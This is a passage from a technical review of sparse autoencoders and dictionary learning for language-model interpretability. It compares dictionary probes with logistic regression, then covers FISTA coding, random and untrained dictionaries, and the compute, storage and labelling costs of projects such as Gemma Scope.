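|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Selected on 14 of 113 tasks; average AUC fell slightly |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
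| Changed test texts | Eight tasks with, for example, translated texts or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembles the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single dictionary probe directly with logistic regression. Each probe added to the toolkit also increases the chance of picking one that did well on the validation data by luck. But the dictionary probes also did worse when they compared the best of them directly with the best baseline. Results were similar in the conditions they repeated on Llama-3.1-8B.

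One of the changed-text tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.999 in English, but this fell to 0.64 when the test sentences were in French, because the latent was inactive on the French phrase. A latent labelled as detecting laboratory equipment did slightly better, at 0.65. Removing latents with seemingly irrelevant labels from the probe raised the AUC on this task and one other, but by only 0.02 to 0.05. The main problem was that the best latent detected an English phrase rather than the concept its label suggested.

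Across eight dictionary designs, from the original ReLU to Matryoshka, Kantamneni and colleagues found that newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. This is consistent with Matryoshka ranking first in SAEBench's sparse probing, because that ranking compares dictionaries with each other, and the best one can still do worse than the raw activation.

### What happened to the gains from pooling

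An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found a small advantage for dictionary probes on one dataset. They took the maximum of each latent over all tokens and, for their baseline, the maximum of each entry of the raw activations. This makes sense for a latent, which is zero unless active, but much less for a single entry of an activation, which has no particular meaning. Taking the maximum of each entry also combines values from different tokens into a vector that the model never produced.

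Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a stronger baseline that learns how to pool the activations. For token activations $x_t$, the attention probe computes

$$\sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{\,q \cdot x_s}}$$

Training sets both $q$, which determines how much each token counts, and $v$, which determines the score each token contributes.

Dictionary probes on the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Pooling the latents over the whole text raised the share to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. Adding the attention probe to the baselines cut it to 8.7%. Kantamneni and colleagues describe the sample as 60 datasets, but their results list only 46, and the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of those.

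Most of the gain therefore came from access to more of the text. On a hate-speech task, for example, the raw-activation baseline scored 0.722 with the last token and 0.812 with attention pooling. The comparison still isn't quite even, because the attention probe learned its pooling from the labels, while the latents were pooled by a fixed rule.

Gallifant and colleagues reported better results for dictionary codes, using pooled and binarised latents, but their baseline from the model's activations used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that binarising the pooled latents made the results worse. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, since the studies also differ in their classifiers and in how they select latents. A fair test of a sparse document embedding needs at least a dense baseline that uses the same tokens.

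### Solving for each code

A code may score below the activation it came from because the dictionary lacks the right directions or because the encoder activates the wrong latents. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried a method that changes both the dictionary and the encoder.

An ordinary encoder calculates a code in one pass, which causes problems when directions overlap. Suppose two unit directions have a dot product of 0.6, and an activation equals the first direction. If the encoder's rows match the directions, the latents' inputs are 1 and 0.6, so the second latent is also active unless its threshold is at least 0.6. With a threshold that high, the encoder would miss weak but genuine cases of the second feature.

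The alternative is to search for the best code for each activation $y$ separately. With the dictionary's directions as the columns of $W$, the best code $h$ is the one that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Wh \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

In the example, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the solution is 0.9 for the first latent and 0 for the second. Once the first latent accounts for most of the activation, using the second would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error.

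The search algorithm, FISTA, starts with a code of zeros. At each step, it changes the code in the direction that most reduces the reconstruction error, then moves every entry a little towards zero, stopping at zero. It also carries over part of the previous change to speed up the search. DL-FISTA also learns a dictionary by alternating between solving for the codes and adjusting the dictionary's directions to fit them.

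Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared DL-FISTA with a TopK autoencoder and a probe on raw activations, using eight text-classification datasets from SAEBench. They tested layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 16,384 latents. Average accuracy was 95.8% for DL-FISTA, 94.6% for TopK and 95.6% for the raw activations. DL-FISTA beat TopK on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. The average gain of 1.2 points means about a fifth fewer errors. DL-FISTA beat the raw activations on six of the eight datasets, but by only 0.2 points on average across all eight. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, its average lead over both was also about 0.2 points.

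DL-FISTA replaces both the encoder and the dictionary, so its consistent gain over TopK could come from either or both. Sparsity could also contribute. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionaries with more active latents made better probes, so DL-FISTA would have an advantage if it left more latents active than TopK did.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the two causes only on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. To measure recovery, they matched latents to true features and averaged the correlations, so 1 means perfect recovery. Replacing the encoder made little difference in most cases, and scores remained roughly 0.15 to 0.4. DL-FISTA with its own dictionary scored about 0.75 to 0.95. With 5,000 features and a better choice of $\lambda$, replacing the encoder raised some scores from about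 0.25 to 0.4, but FISTA with the true dictionary reached about 0.95.

On this evidence, the dictionary causes much more of the loss than the encoder. But this may not apply to the Gemma result, because TopK was the exception. With 100 true features, its directions were already close to the correct ones (average cosine similarity 0.93). Running FISTA on Gemma's TopK dictionary would show how much of the 1.2 points comes from the encoder.

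The search also takes much more computation than one pass. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 200 steps per input at evaluation. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 entries, so a one-pass encoder with 16,384 latents needs about 38 million multiplications. A FISTA step needs at least twice that, once to decode the current code and once to compare the error with every direction. Over 200 steps, this is about 400 times as many as the encoder needs. The version they describe multiplies by a precomputed matrix and needs about 1,400 times as many at this size. The difference in running time could be smaller, since a graphics processor does many multiplications at once, but they don't report a time per text for Gemma. On synthetic data, the running time was similar to that of autoencoders up to about 1,000 latents, then rose to as much as 6,000 seconds for the largest dictionaries.

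### New combinations of known features

The datasets used with Gemma test the classifier on the same kinds of text it was trained on. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that sparse codes should help more when familiar features appear in new combinations, but tested this only on synthetic data.

A linear probe can fail on combinations of features that were absent from its training data. Suppose a two-entry activation represents three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), and the probe must detect whether the first feature's strength is above 0.5. If the training data combines feature 1 only with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, a probe that checks whether the first entry exceeds 0.5 is always right on that data. But if feature 1 at strength 0.9 is combined with feature 3 at 0.8, the activation is (0.42, −0.64), and the probe wrongly classifies feature 1 as not above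 0.5. Only one combination of at most two features, with positive strengths, gives this activation, so a method that finds the sparse code can still recover feature 1's strength of 0.9.

In the larger synthetic tests, FISTA with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 features. With up to 500 features, DL-FISTA also beat the linear probe, by 92% to 83% in one comparison. With more features, it did worse than the probe because it no longer learned the right directions. Ordinary autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

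These results show that sparse coding can solve a problem that a linear probe can't, if the dictionary is good enough. They don't explain the living-room failure, where the language changed and the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Testing the idea on real text would require a benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts during training, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public one.

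### A label for each word

A document vector can't fully represent properties of single words, because pooling discards positions. For example, "drink" is a verb in "we drink after the walk" and a noun in "we walk after the drink". A classifier given one vector per document could at best estimate how many nouns the document contains.

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested whether token codes contain this information. They ran an English corpus of about 252,000 tokens through Llama-3-8B and used a dictionary of 131,072 latents to encode the activations at layer 30, near the model's output. Classifiers then assigned each word one of 17 parts of speech. Macro F1 gives rare parts of speech as much weight as common ones.

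| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Token codes, layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Raw activations, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Word embeddings, before the first layer | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The classifier does as well with word embeddings, which contain no context, as it does with the codes. The word alone is often enough to identify the part of speech. For example, "the" is always a determiner. The classifier does better with the raw activations at layer 30, which suggests that the codes lose some of the contextual information needed for words like "drink", which can be a noun or a verb. To test how well a classifier could do by memorising words, Bondielli and colleagues gave each word a random part of speech. Accuracy fell to 0.54, so memorising words can't account for the whole score.

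They also looked for a small group of latents for each part of speech, so that 95% of its words activated at least one latent in the group. The groups contained 498 different latents in total, and a classifier using only those was 87% accurate, compared with 24% for 498 random latents. This narrows the search to a few hundred latents, but the dictionary doesn't give a separate latent for "noun". The groups overlap a lot, and the latents for adjectives, for example, are often active on nouns. The groups scored 0.27 on average, on a scale where 1 means that a group is active only on its own part of speech and 0.06 means that it is equally active on all of them.

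### Finding a concept without labels

All these tests start with a property that someone has already named and labelled. As *Position* argues, poor results on such tests don't carry over to discovery, where a researcher has no labels for training a probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues' own results give this argument some support. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a latent active mostly on punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. This led the researchers to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, a latent for ungrammatical text was active on sentences such as "An example of these substances be tobacco", which CoLA labels as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the CoLA labels they checked. On the disputed sentences, the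 single latent agreed with the vote more often than either a 128-latent probe or logistic regression on raw activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues then used ordinary logistic regression to find both problems too, by looking at the tokens and sentences it scored highest. That weakens the claim that a dictionary was necessary, but the logistic regression still depended on the datasets' labels. They also acknowledge that a dictionary can separate several features, while an ordinary classifier combines everything useful into one direction.

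The poor probing results therefore do not refute the argument for using dictionaries to discover concepts, but that use must be tested separately. The right baseline is another method for exploring unlabelled text, such as clustering or having a language model read it. Jiang and colleagues' dictionary had mixed results against such methods. Once a dictionary has suggested a concept, a researcher can label some examples and train an ordinary probe to detect it.

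## Dictionaries with little or no training

Most token-level dictionaries are trained on hundreds of millions of activations or more. Researchers can test how much this training improves fidelity by leaving most of it out. Some have replaced the learned directions with stored activations or with directions from the model's weights. Others have fixed parts of a dictionary at random values to see which scores get worse.

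### Stored activations

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, build a dictionary from activations that the model has already produced, each scaled to length 1. To encode a new activation, they use matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks one direction at a time:

1. Find the stored activation that has the largest dot product with the new one, whether positive or negative.
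2. Subtract the part of the new activation that lies along it. The size of that part becomes an entry in the code.
3. Repeat with whatever remains until the code has the chosen number of entries.

Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the new activation is (2, 0.5). The dot products are 2.0 and 1.6, so matching pursuit picks the first direction with a strength of 2.0, which leaves (0, 0.5). It then picks the second with a strength of 0.4, which leaves (−0.24, 0.18), a squared error of 0.09. Strengths of 1.625 and 0.625 would have reconstructed the activation perfectly, but matching pursuit doesn't correct the first strength when it makes the second pick. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a variant that readjusts all the strengths after each pick, would find them. The paper's pseudocode for training names this variant, but its text describes the plain version.

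Leask and colleagues use the same procedure to build the dictionary. They start with common activations, then go through a set of texts and encode each activation with the current dictionary. If the squared error exceeds a threshold, they add the activation to the dictionary. With a threshold of 0.05, they would add the activation in the example. A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary and smaller errors.

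Building these dictionaries takes little time because it needs no gradient descent and only about a million tokens. Leask and colleagues put the training time at 1% of an autoencoder's, although their figures for GPT-2 small show a smaller saving, with an average of 8 minutes compared with two to eight hours, or roughly 2% to 7%. They also built dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B on one consumer graphics card, but collecting the activations still required running the full models. Collecting enough activations for a benchmark was too expensive, so the evidence that these two dictionaries work is a few hand-picked examples, such as a latent for words of surprise.

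Leask and colleagues used the substitution test to measure reconstruction on smaller models. On two Pythia models, ITDA generally preserved the model's predictions better than ReLU autoencoders but worse than TopK ones. On Gemma 2 2B it did substantially worse than trained dictionaries. Leask and colleagues are inconsistent about label scores. In the introduction they call ITDA's scores comparable to those of autoencoders, but in the discussion they say that ITDA does worse than TopK and other recent designs on both interpretability and reconstruction. Training therefore seems to improve fidelity somewhat, and more on Gemma than on Pythia.

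Each ITDA latent comes with a ready-made label, the token and text that produced its stored activation. These labels can mislead because a reader can't tell from them whether the stored activation matched an input because of its word or its topic. One latent in the Llama 70B dictionary comes from the word "a" in a text offering homework help, and the inputs that activate it most are about helping students. For the word "information" in a patent for a camera system, the strongest of the 40 latents comes from a text on a related topic, electronic imaging, but the fifth comes from a text about pregnancy that also contains the word "information".

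Encoding takes more computation than with an autoencoder, because every step of matching pursuit compares the remainder with the whole dictionary. The Llama 70B dictionary has 17,939 latents, and each activation has 8,192 entries, so one comparison takes about 147 million multiplications and 40 steps take about 5.9 billion. A one-pass encoder of the same size would need only 147 million. Storing the dot products between all pairs of latents, about 322 million numbers, would remove most of the difference. Even without that, encoding an activation takes much less computation than running Llama 70B, which needs roughly 70 billion multiplications per token.

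### Directions from the output matrix

A model's weights can supply a dictionary too. The word scores that SPLADE uses are dot products between the final activation and the rows of an output matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. These rows are also vectors in the activation space, and reading them doesn't require running the model on any text.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, keep only whether each entry of a vector is positive or negative. They take a word and find the words with the most similar patterns of signs, then cluster these neighbours into groups. The neighbours of "France", for example, separate into names for its capital and names of other countries. A concept is then the set of $n$ entries on which a group's signs agree. Its score on a token is the share of those entries where the token has the expected sign. With each sign written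 as 1 or −1, $e_j$ for the expected sign of entry $j$ and $u_j$ for the token's, this is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j\,u_j\right)$$

because each match adds 1 to the sum and each mismatch subtracts 1. If a concept has 40 entries and a token matches 34 of them, the sum is 28 and the score is 0.85. An unrelated token would match about half by chance, so a vector of these scores isn't sparse unless one adds a threshold. The method also has no decoder, so it has no FVE. The closest thing to a fidelity test is what happens when every entry of the final activation becomes 1 or −1. Across four models, this preserved 56% to 94% of top-five next-token accuracy, while shuffling the signs reduced it to zero.

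Nalagatla and colleagues used sparse probing on four datasets to compare 16,000 concepts from the output matrix of Gemma 3 4B with Google's trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents. They averaged both kinds of code over each document's tokens. The table gives the sign dictionary's accuracy minus the trained dictionary's, in percentage points. An asterisk means the 95% interval includes zero.

| Layer | 1 feature | 5 features | 10 features | 50 features |
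|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3.2* | −6.9 | −7.2 | −3.2 |
| 19 | −0.2* | −2.4 | −1.5 | −0.1* |
| 25 | −5.4 | −2.0 | −1.1 | +0.2* |
| 32 | −7.3 | −2.6 | −1.2 | +0.3* |

With 50 features, the untrained dictionary matches the trained ones at three of the four layers, even though it is the same at every layer and each of the others was trained for its own. But the test is easy with 50 features. At layer 25, the trained dictionary was already 94.0% accurate with five features and never rose above 94.9%, so it had little room to improve as features were added. With one feature, the trained dictionaries lead by 5.4 points at layer 25 and 7.3 at layer 32, which suggests that their single latents match whole topics better.

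Layer 5 is the exception, probably because early layers arrange information differently from the last layer. Suppose an early layer represents sport along the direction (1, 0), later layers move it to (0, 1), and the output row for "football" points along (0, 1). An early activation of (3, 0) then has a dot product of zero with that row, even though sport is clearly present. An autoencoder trained on the early layer could learn the direction (1, 0).

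Other results from Nalagatla and colleagues fit this explanation. When they read each layer using sign patterns collected at that layer, they could detect at least 98% of their hand-picked concepts at every depth. But picking out the model's answer from a set of candidates worked well only in late layers, and accuracy peaked 74% to 89% of the way through the model. The entries that best detect a concept were also almost uncorrelated with those that best promote its words in the output. The early layers therefore contain the concepts, but the output matrix is a poor guide to where they are in those layers.

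He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, also start from the output matrix but do train a dictionary. Their autoencoder learns to reconstruct the matrix's rows, while a second term in the loss keeps the top word's score close to its original value on samples of English text. Training takes about 6 to 12 hours on one A40 graphics card. The result expresses the row $w_v$ for word $v$ as the average row $\mu$, plus a sum of shared features $d_i$ with strengths $z_{v,i}$, plus an error $r_v$. For an activation $h$, the word's score becomes

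$$h \cdot w_v = h \cdot \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,(h \cdot d_i) + h \cdot r_v$$

The sparse code here represents the word, and the text affects the score only through $h$. For a sentence about a programmer who reproduced a crash and filed a report, Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 points above "insect". The features contribute 20.43 points and the error −0.06, and the largest contributions come from features for software defects. A vocabulary-based vector such as SPLADE's would give such a score as a single number, without splitting it by feature.

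Across 8,009 such differences from six models, the median error was 10.1%, and the reconstruction favoured the same word as the model in 92.6% of cases. A stricter test replaces the entire output matrix with its reconstruction. For Gemma-4-E2B, the reconstruction explained most of the variance in the rows but kept the model's top word in only 33% of cases. Even a small error in a row can change which of thousands of words ranks first.

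To read an earlier layer, He and colleagues first apply a lens, which converts the activation into the form that the output matrix takes as input. This conversion can depend on the lens's training data. They fitted one lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same activations from Qwen3.5-9B. The same feature contributed most to each lens's top word on 75% of prompts at layer 26, but on only 26% at layer 21, so the findings at layer 21 depend much more on the choice of lens. Shared features are still useful for comparing lenses, since the two top words differed on about half the prompts at layer 26. In one case, one lens gave "London" and the other gave the Chinese word for London, with the same feature contributing most to both.

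### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual scores can tell a trained dictionary from one that is partly random. They trained four kinds of dictionary on the same 500 million tokens:

- An ordinary autoencoder, with everything trained.
- A frozen decoder, where the directions stay at random values and only the encoder and the biases learn.
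- A soft-frozen decoder, where each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.
- A frozen encoder, where the weights that detect each latent stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries of 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Random guessing scores 0.5 on probing. Causal editing is the RAVEL test of whether an edit can change one fact about a city without changing others.

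| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against the trained dictionary's 0.90, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matches the trained dictionary on every measure. Across three layers and two dictionary designs, the trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 comparisons on one-latent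 probing and 20 on editing.

An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because the editing score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves the others alone. In one failed run, the dictionary explained no variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore poor. At the other two layers, even the trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the baselines' similar scores there are not informative.

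The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline, but it's also the least random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction perpendicular to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. At a limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 to a perpendicular direction, causal editing fell only to 0.681 and one-latent probing to 0.637. These results are better evidence for their argument than the main result, because training could change so little of each direction.

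Their test on synthetic data doesn't require choosing a baseline, because the true features are known. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs recovered almost none of them. In a second version, which is closer to real text, some features were active on about one input in 16 and others on one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The setting may be harder than a real model, since about 20 features share only 100 dimensions and so overlap heavily. But it shows that explained variance can stay high while a dictionary misses almost all the rare features.

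### Random directions are hard to name

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) seems to contradict these results. It uses a trained dictionary of 65,536 latents for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict from a clinical trial's registered plan whether the trial will be completed. To check whether the trained dictionary mattered, Shen repeated the procedure with a random dictionary of the same size and with the 4,096 entries of the raw activation.

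The random dictionary has no trained parts. For an activation $h$, it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(Rh)$, where the rows of $R$ are random unit vectors, and keeps the 24 largest values for each token. In the label tests, one language model names each feature that the classifier selects, and a second model uses only that name to pick out the passages in which the feature is active. A name passes if the Matthews correlation is at least 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first row of the table uses trial criteria that medical experts annotated with 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or an allergy. The other rows concern trial completion.

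| Test | Trained dictionary | Random dictionary | Raw entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that one feature detects with F1 above 0.5 | 58 | 19 | 5 |
| Names that pass on the strongest activations | 46% | 20% | 25% |
| Names that pass with weak activations included | 25% | 4% | 7% |

The trained dictionary is clearly better on every row. Most of the apparent conflict with Korznikov and colleagues arises because the two studies left different parts of the dictionary random. A label describes when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.88 on labels in the detailed results, has a fully trained encoder. With the frozen encoder, which is much closer to Shen's random dictionary, only about 30% of latents had a label accuracy above 0.7. Both studies therefore find that latents with random encoders are usually hard to label.

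The pass marks also differ. Shen's threshold, a Matthews correlation of 0.7, corresponds to 85% accuracy when half the passages are active and the errors are balanced, so 70% accuracy would fail. Shen's passages also all come from medical trials, where a vague label such as "health" would fit both active and inactive passages. Korznikov and colleagues used random inactive passages from general web text, which are easier to rule out. They also sampled latents at random, while Shen tested those that the classifier had selected. Running Shen's label tests on a frozen-decoder dictionary would show how much each difference matters.

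The studies largely agree on prediction. Shen reports that the trained dictionary's classifier was "at least as accurate" as the random dictionary's on trial completion, a much weaker claim than the one about labels. The trained dictionary's classifier beat the raw entries by 7.9 points, but that comparison used only the two largest entries per token. A more flexible classifier scored 70.4% on the full raw activations, and a comparable one scored 69.3% on the trained latents, a difference well within sampling error.

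These results suggest that training the encoder makes latents much easier to name, and that training both the encoder and the decoder greatly improves reconstruction. Neither appears to help a classifier as much, since it can combine several poor features or pick the best from tens of thousands.

### What pooled vectors inherit

These studies already test pooled codes directly. In their probing tests, Korznikov and colleagues follow SAEBench and average each latent over a text, and Nalagatla and colleagues also average over documents. Shen counts a feature as present if it is among the 24 largest on at least one of the first 512 tokens, so his vectors resemble the binarised ones that Jiang and colleagues use. In all three studies, dictionaries with little or no training came fairly close to trained ones at classification, so a good classification score is weak evidence that a pooled vector's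 entries stand for meaningful features.

Faulty labels are a bigger problem, because people use them to filter and interpret pooled vectors. In Shen's test, nearly half of the trained dictionary's labels passed on the strongest activations, but only a quarter passed when weak ones were included. If a latent labelled "pregnancy" also activates weakly on other medical conditions, one such token is enough for a long document's binarised vector to record a mention of pregnancy. Averaging would reduce the effect of a single weak activation, but also that of a single real mention.

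For each feature that affects a prediction, Shen shows the passage where it is most active, so a reader can check the label against the text. Deleting the passages behind the five largest contributions changed the classifier's prediction of trial completion 2.6 times as much as deleting random passages. The explanation is therefore reasonably faithful to the classifier, though the deletion test doesn't check whether Llama uses the same features. The explanation can also be incomplete, since 42% of the features shown were active elsewhere in the document.

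A random dictionary needs no training and would be a useful baseline for other uses of pooled vectors. In Jiang and colleagues' comparisons between models, for example, one could replace the trained dictionary with a random one, keep the labelling and the final check by a judge model, and count how many differences still pass. If the count barely fell, the results would depend mostly on the language models that write and check the hypotheses.

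## What each approach costs

Running the language model usually takes far more computation than training a dictionary, so skipping the training saves relatively little. Every text requires running the model to get the activations, encoding them and storing the codes. A researcher trains the dictionary and labels its latents only once, and can then reuse both for all later texts and questions.

### A budget for a billion tokens

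The estimates below assume a model with 9 billion parameters and activations of 4,096 entries, and a dictionary of 65,536 latents with 128 active per code. Wang and colleagues used these settings to read one layer of Qwen on a billion tokens. Each multiplication and each addition counts as one operation. The estimates exclude smaller steps, such as picking the largest latents, and the extra computation for attention on long texts.

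Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so 18 billion here. Encoding multiplies the activation by every row of the encoder, which takes

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 65{,}536 \approx 0.54 \text{ billion}$$

operations per token, or 3% as many. Stopping the model early saves more than that. If the chosen layer is two-thirds of the way through, the run takes about 12 billion operations instead of 18 billion.

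Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each example, two to compute the output and four to work out how to change the weights. The encoder and decoder together have 537 million weights, so each example takes about 3.2 billion operations.

The table converts these figures to time at 100 trillion operations a second, which one data-centre graphics card can sustain. The times are based on using the same billion tokens to train the dictionary and to do the analysis, so the model runs only once.

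| | One code per token | One code per 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Running the full model | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| Training the dictionary | 9 hours | 4 minutes |
| Encoding | 1.5 hours | 42 seconds |
| Storing the codes | 512 GB | 4 GB |

Pooling before encoding saves little computation because the model still has to process every token. The total falls from about 60 hours to 50, mostly because the dictionary trains on fewer examples. With a ready-made dictionary, pooling first saves only the 1.5 hours of encoding.

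Even the saving in training depends on how many examples a passage dictionary needs. A billion tokens yield only 7.8 million passage averages at 128 tokens per passage. Training on a billion averages would require running the model on 128 billion tokens, which would take 6,400 hours. Wang and colleagues' Mean-Chunk dictionary explained 93.8% of the variance in chunk averages after training on about five million of them, so good reconstruction seems to need far fewer than a billion. Nobody has shown whether rare latents would benefit from more examples.

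Encoding can take much more computation than this. For activations with $d$ entries, a dictionary of $m$ latents and a model with $P$ parameters, encoding takes $dm/P$ times as much computation as running the model. With a million latents instead of 65,536, that share would rise from 3% to 48%. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about a million latents in *Gemma Scope* for Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters and activations of 2,304 entries. Encoding a token with one of these dictionaries takes about 93% as much computation as running the model, so pooling activations before encoding would nearly halve the total.

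### Storage

Each active entry in a sparse code takes 4 bytes in this budget. Two bytes identify the latent, since they can distinguish 65,536 values, and two store its strength. A code with 128 active latents takes 512 bytes. The raw activations would take 8.2 TB at 16 bits per entry. Sparse coding reduces this 16-fold, and keeping one code per 128 tokens reduces it another 128-fold.

The 4 GB figure applies only if pooling comes before encoding. Vectors pooled after encoding can have more active entries, so the collection could take from 4 GB to 512 GB, depending on how many latents the tokens share. If each token after the first adds ten new latents, the collection takes 44 GB. Dense embeddings of 1,536 entries would take 24 GB at 16 bits per entry, so a sparse embedding can take more space than a dense one.

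Binarised vectors have a lower maximum size. Storing one bit for each of the 65,536 latents takes 8,192 bytes per passage, or 64 GB in total, however many latents are active.

Raw activations are a bigger storage problem while the dictionary is training. Lieberum and colleagues saved theirs at 32 bits per entry, and 8 billion tokens from a single site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took about 110 TB. They still recommend saving activations if there is room, because they calculate that storing them for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. But the disks must be fast, because training one dictionary on Gemma 2 9B at full speed requires reading more than a gigabyte a second. Without such disks, or when the researcher already knows the exact training settings, it can be better to generate the activations during training and discard them.

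Training on averages mostly avoids this problem. The averages in the worked budget take 64 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop, instead of 8.2 TB. For a small research group, the reduction in storage may matter more than the nine hours of training time.

### What Gemma Scope took

The budget above covers one dictionary for one layer. Circuit analysis usually needs dictionaries for many layers, and training them all can take far more compute than running the model.

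Gemma Scope has more than 400 dictionaries in its main release, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues trained each on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project saved about 22 petabytes of activations and used more than 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, a fifth of its training comes to about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, which would take the single graphics card in the worked budget 20 years.

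Most of that probably went into training the dictionaries. Running Gemma 2 9B on 8 billion tokens would take about 400 hours on the same card, and one run can supply activations for every layer. Training one dictionary of 131,000 latents on those tokens would take about 125 hours. Gemma Scope has dictionaries of this size for three sites in each of the model's 42 layers, which makes 126 counting only one level of sparsity. Training them all would take nearly 16,000 hours, about 40 times as long as running the model.

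Lieberum and colleagues report timings in the same range. Each training step for a 131,000-latent dictionary took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, with a batch of 4,096 activations. At that speed, training on 8 billion activations takes about 24 hours.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the larger successor to *Gemma Scope*, covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters.

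Dictionaries that span several layers need especially large amounts of memory and computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent needs a separate output direction for every layer it writes to. With 26 layers, a latent in the first layer needs 26 directions and one in the last layer needs one, an average of 13.5. The number of weights therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) skipped inactive latents, so computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The weights still took up memory, and the researchers had to split them across many devices. They also shortened training by starting from dictionaries already trained on single layers. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

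### Writing and checking labels

Labelling latents is cheap if a language model writes each label once. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost at $200 per million latents, using Llama 3.1 70B with 40 examples of 32 tokens each per latent. At that price, labelling the 65,536 latents in the worked budget would cost about $13.

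Refining the labels costs more. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) proposes a label, writes new texts to test it, checks whether they activate the latent, and revises the label over four rounds. This takes 13 calls to a language model and costs $0.006 per latent with GPT-4o-mini, 34 times as much as a single attempt. Refining every label in the dictionary would cost about $390, and could approach $8,500 with the most expensive models, so it makes sense to refine only the labels that a conclusion depends on.

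Checking labels can also cost much more than writing them. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) cites an estimate of $3,600 for checking 100,000 latents with the older protocol, in which a model predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token. The estimate assumes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 100 passages per latent. The scorer Jev reduces this to $931 with a two-level scale or $2,222 with ten levels. Writing the same 100,000 labels would cost $20 at Paulo and colleagues' price. To check labels, they ask the scoring model only whether a whole passage activates the latent, which requires far less output but can't show whether the label identifies the right token.

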